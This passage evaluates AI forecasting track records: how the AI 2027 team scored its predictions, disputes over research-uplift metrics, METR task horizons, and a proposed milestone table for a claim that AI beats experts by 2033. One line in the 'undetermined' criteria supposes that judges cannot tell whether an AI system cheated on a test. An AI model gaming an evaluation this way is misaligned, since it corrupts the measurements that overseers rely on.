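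The headline figure depends on how AI Futures Project pooled its 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, so it averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging all 15 individually would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. To see how the methods can differ, suppose the seven computing predictions had a pace of 1.0 and the other eight, in four categories, had a pace of 0.55. The individual average would be 0.76, and the average of the five categories would be 0.64. Pooling by category is more sensible here because seven forecasts about computing power are hardly seven separate tests, but the grader should choose a method before seeing which gives the more favorable result.

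The choice of reference line matters just as much. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data suggested about 75 percent. The August update gave 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and the averaging. By then Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had dropped some old predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, which had gone badly, and those about late-2025 computing. Progress probably sped up relative to the scenario, but the change in which predictions were counted makes it hard to tell by how much.

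A pace below 1 doesn't mean the forecasters were wrong by that amount. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who wrote *AI 2027*, have since explained that 2027 was their most likely year and that their median dates were later. If the median dates were their actual forecast, events could lag behind the scenario and still match that forecast.

### Which metrics matter most

An average pace gives a company's valuation the same weight as its use of AI in research. A post on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the scenario depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research, a metric called uplift, and that the pace for uplift was only 17 percent. The post argued that the 65 percent mostly reflected metrics such as benchmark scores and data centres.

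Kokotajlo replied that the 17 percent came from an overestimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, and that uplift had since grown at about the expected rate. Suppose the scenario assumed that AI already made research 1.3 times as fast and would make it 1.6 times as fast by the end of the year, but the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. Uplift would then have grown at 17 percent of the expected pace if measured from the assumed start (0.05 of 0.30), but at 83 percent if measured from the true start (0.25 of 0.30). In the same discussion, Lifland described the figure as progress that was 17 percent slower than predicted, so the graders didn't explain it consistently.

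The critic was right that uplift deserves more weight if the question is whether AI research will accelerate, but it deserves less for the 2023 claim, which is about beating experts in six fields by any method. A tester should choose the weights to fit the claim and publish the results for each metric as well as the average.

By November, the same team had reversed its verdict on acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November had been below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. Everyone on the team now expected an AI system that could replace the best human AI researchers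 to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

A result this unlikely under a model is good evidence against the model, provided the measurement is right. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, with the same 80 percent share, AI would account for a speed-up of only 1.24. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blogger at TheZvi agrees with the direction of the update but worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below half.

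Task lengths show the opposite error. Naam calculates that, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, AI completes real work tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated these lengths by more than a hundredfold. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers rather than specialists. Still, a scenario can be five months late on one measure and far too early on another, so averaging the two would not accurately describe either.

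### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

These checks assume that someone who forecasts next year well is worth trusting about 2033. There is little evidence either way. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. Astral Codex Ten says researchers mostly study short-range forecasts because they don't want to wait decades for results, and mentions one exception, a study of 25-year forecasts. That study tested human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether AI forecasters, which now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, can forecast well that far ahead.

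In the available comparisons on AI, the 2022 tournament and the survey that Epoch AI analysed, short-range accuracy barely distinguished between people with opposite long-range views. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless. Two forecasters who disagree about when a trend will bend can both predict next year's scores by extending it, so those scores won't distinguish between them.

Long-range forecasts also change a lot in response to recent news. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. Large revisions can be reasonable when the evidence is strong, but they suggest the earlier date should have had wide error bars.

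Researchers could avoid the wait by building an AI system with no knowledge of recent events and asking it to forecast them. They could then score decades of its forecasts in a day, although the results would apply to that system and not to human experts.

### Milestones for the 2023 claim

The schedule below covers different kinds of work so that a single advance is less likely to determine the result in every row. The probabilities are rough judgements, and testers should replace them with their own before the first date.

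| Date | Milestone | Chance if the narrow claim will come true | Chance if it won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2027 | Software maintainers, not knowing who wrote what, accept an AI system's changes as often as human ones | 70% | 35% |
| 22 May 2028 | Human graders accept AI work on half of the Remote Labor Index projects | 65% | 25% |
| 22 May 2029 | AI beats the median expert in law and in healthcare on new tasks, half of which leave out an important fact | 65% | 20% |
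| 22 May 2030 | AI wins four of the ten fields in a trial run of the draft criteria | 75% | 25% |
| 22 May 2031 | AI wins six fields in a second trial with new tasks | 70% | 15% |

If the claim starts at even odds, meeting the 2027 milestone would raise its probability to 67 percent. The tester should then revise the next row from 65 and 25 percent to perhaps 75 and 45 percent, because systems that satisfy maintainers are more likely to satisfy clients too. Meeting the 2028 milestone as well would raise the probability to 77 percent. Without the revision it would rise to 84 percent, because the tester would be counting some of the same progress twice.

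None of these milestones uses a time horizon, because a milestone must still be measurable when its date arrives. The *AI 2027* team listed an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, as the scenario's pace for the end of 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

### Early success, failure and "undetermined"

1. **Early success.** The claim comes true early if AI wins six fields under the full draft rules in two consecutive annual tests with new tasks. If each test had a 5 percent chance of a lucky pass, four tests from 2030 to 2033 would produce at least one about 19 percent of the time, but two in a row less than 1 percent of the time.
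2. **Failure.** A missed milestone lowers the probability, but nothing before the deadline can make the claim false. Even if AI misses all five, a new model could still pass in the last few months. The final no comes only from the 2033 test.
3. **Undetermined.** A milestone is undetermined if no valid test exists by its date, or if judges can't tell whether a system cheated. Testers get six more months to fix the problem. After that, they leave the probability unchanged, unless the reason is itself informative, such as every developer refusing to enter.

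*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to leave an embarrassing prediction open indefinitely.

Forecasters who assume no deliberate slowdown in AI development should define beforehand what would count as one. Otherwise, they could blame any miss on a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, for example, assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they could not be scored if governments halted training. The 2023 claim has no such condition, so it would be false if a pause kept AI behind the experts until after 22 May 2033.
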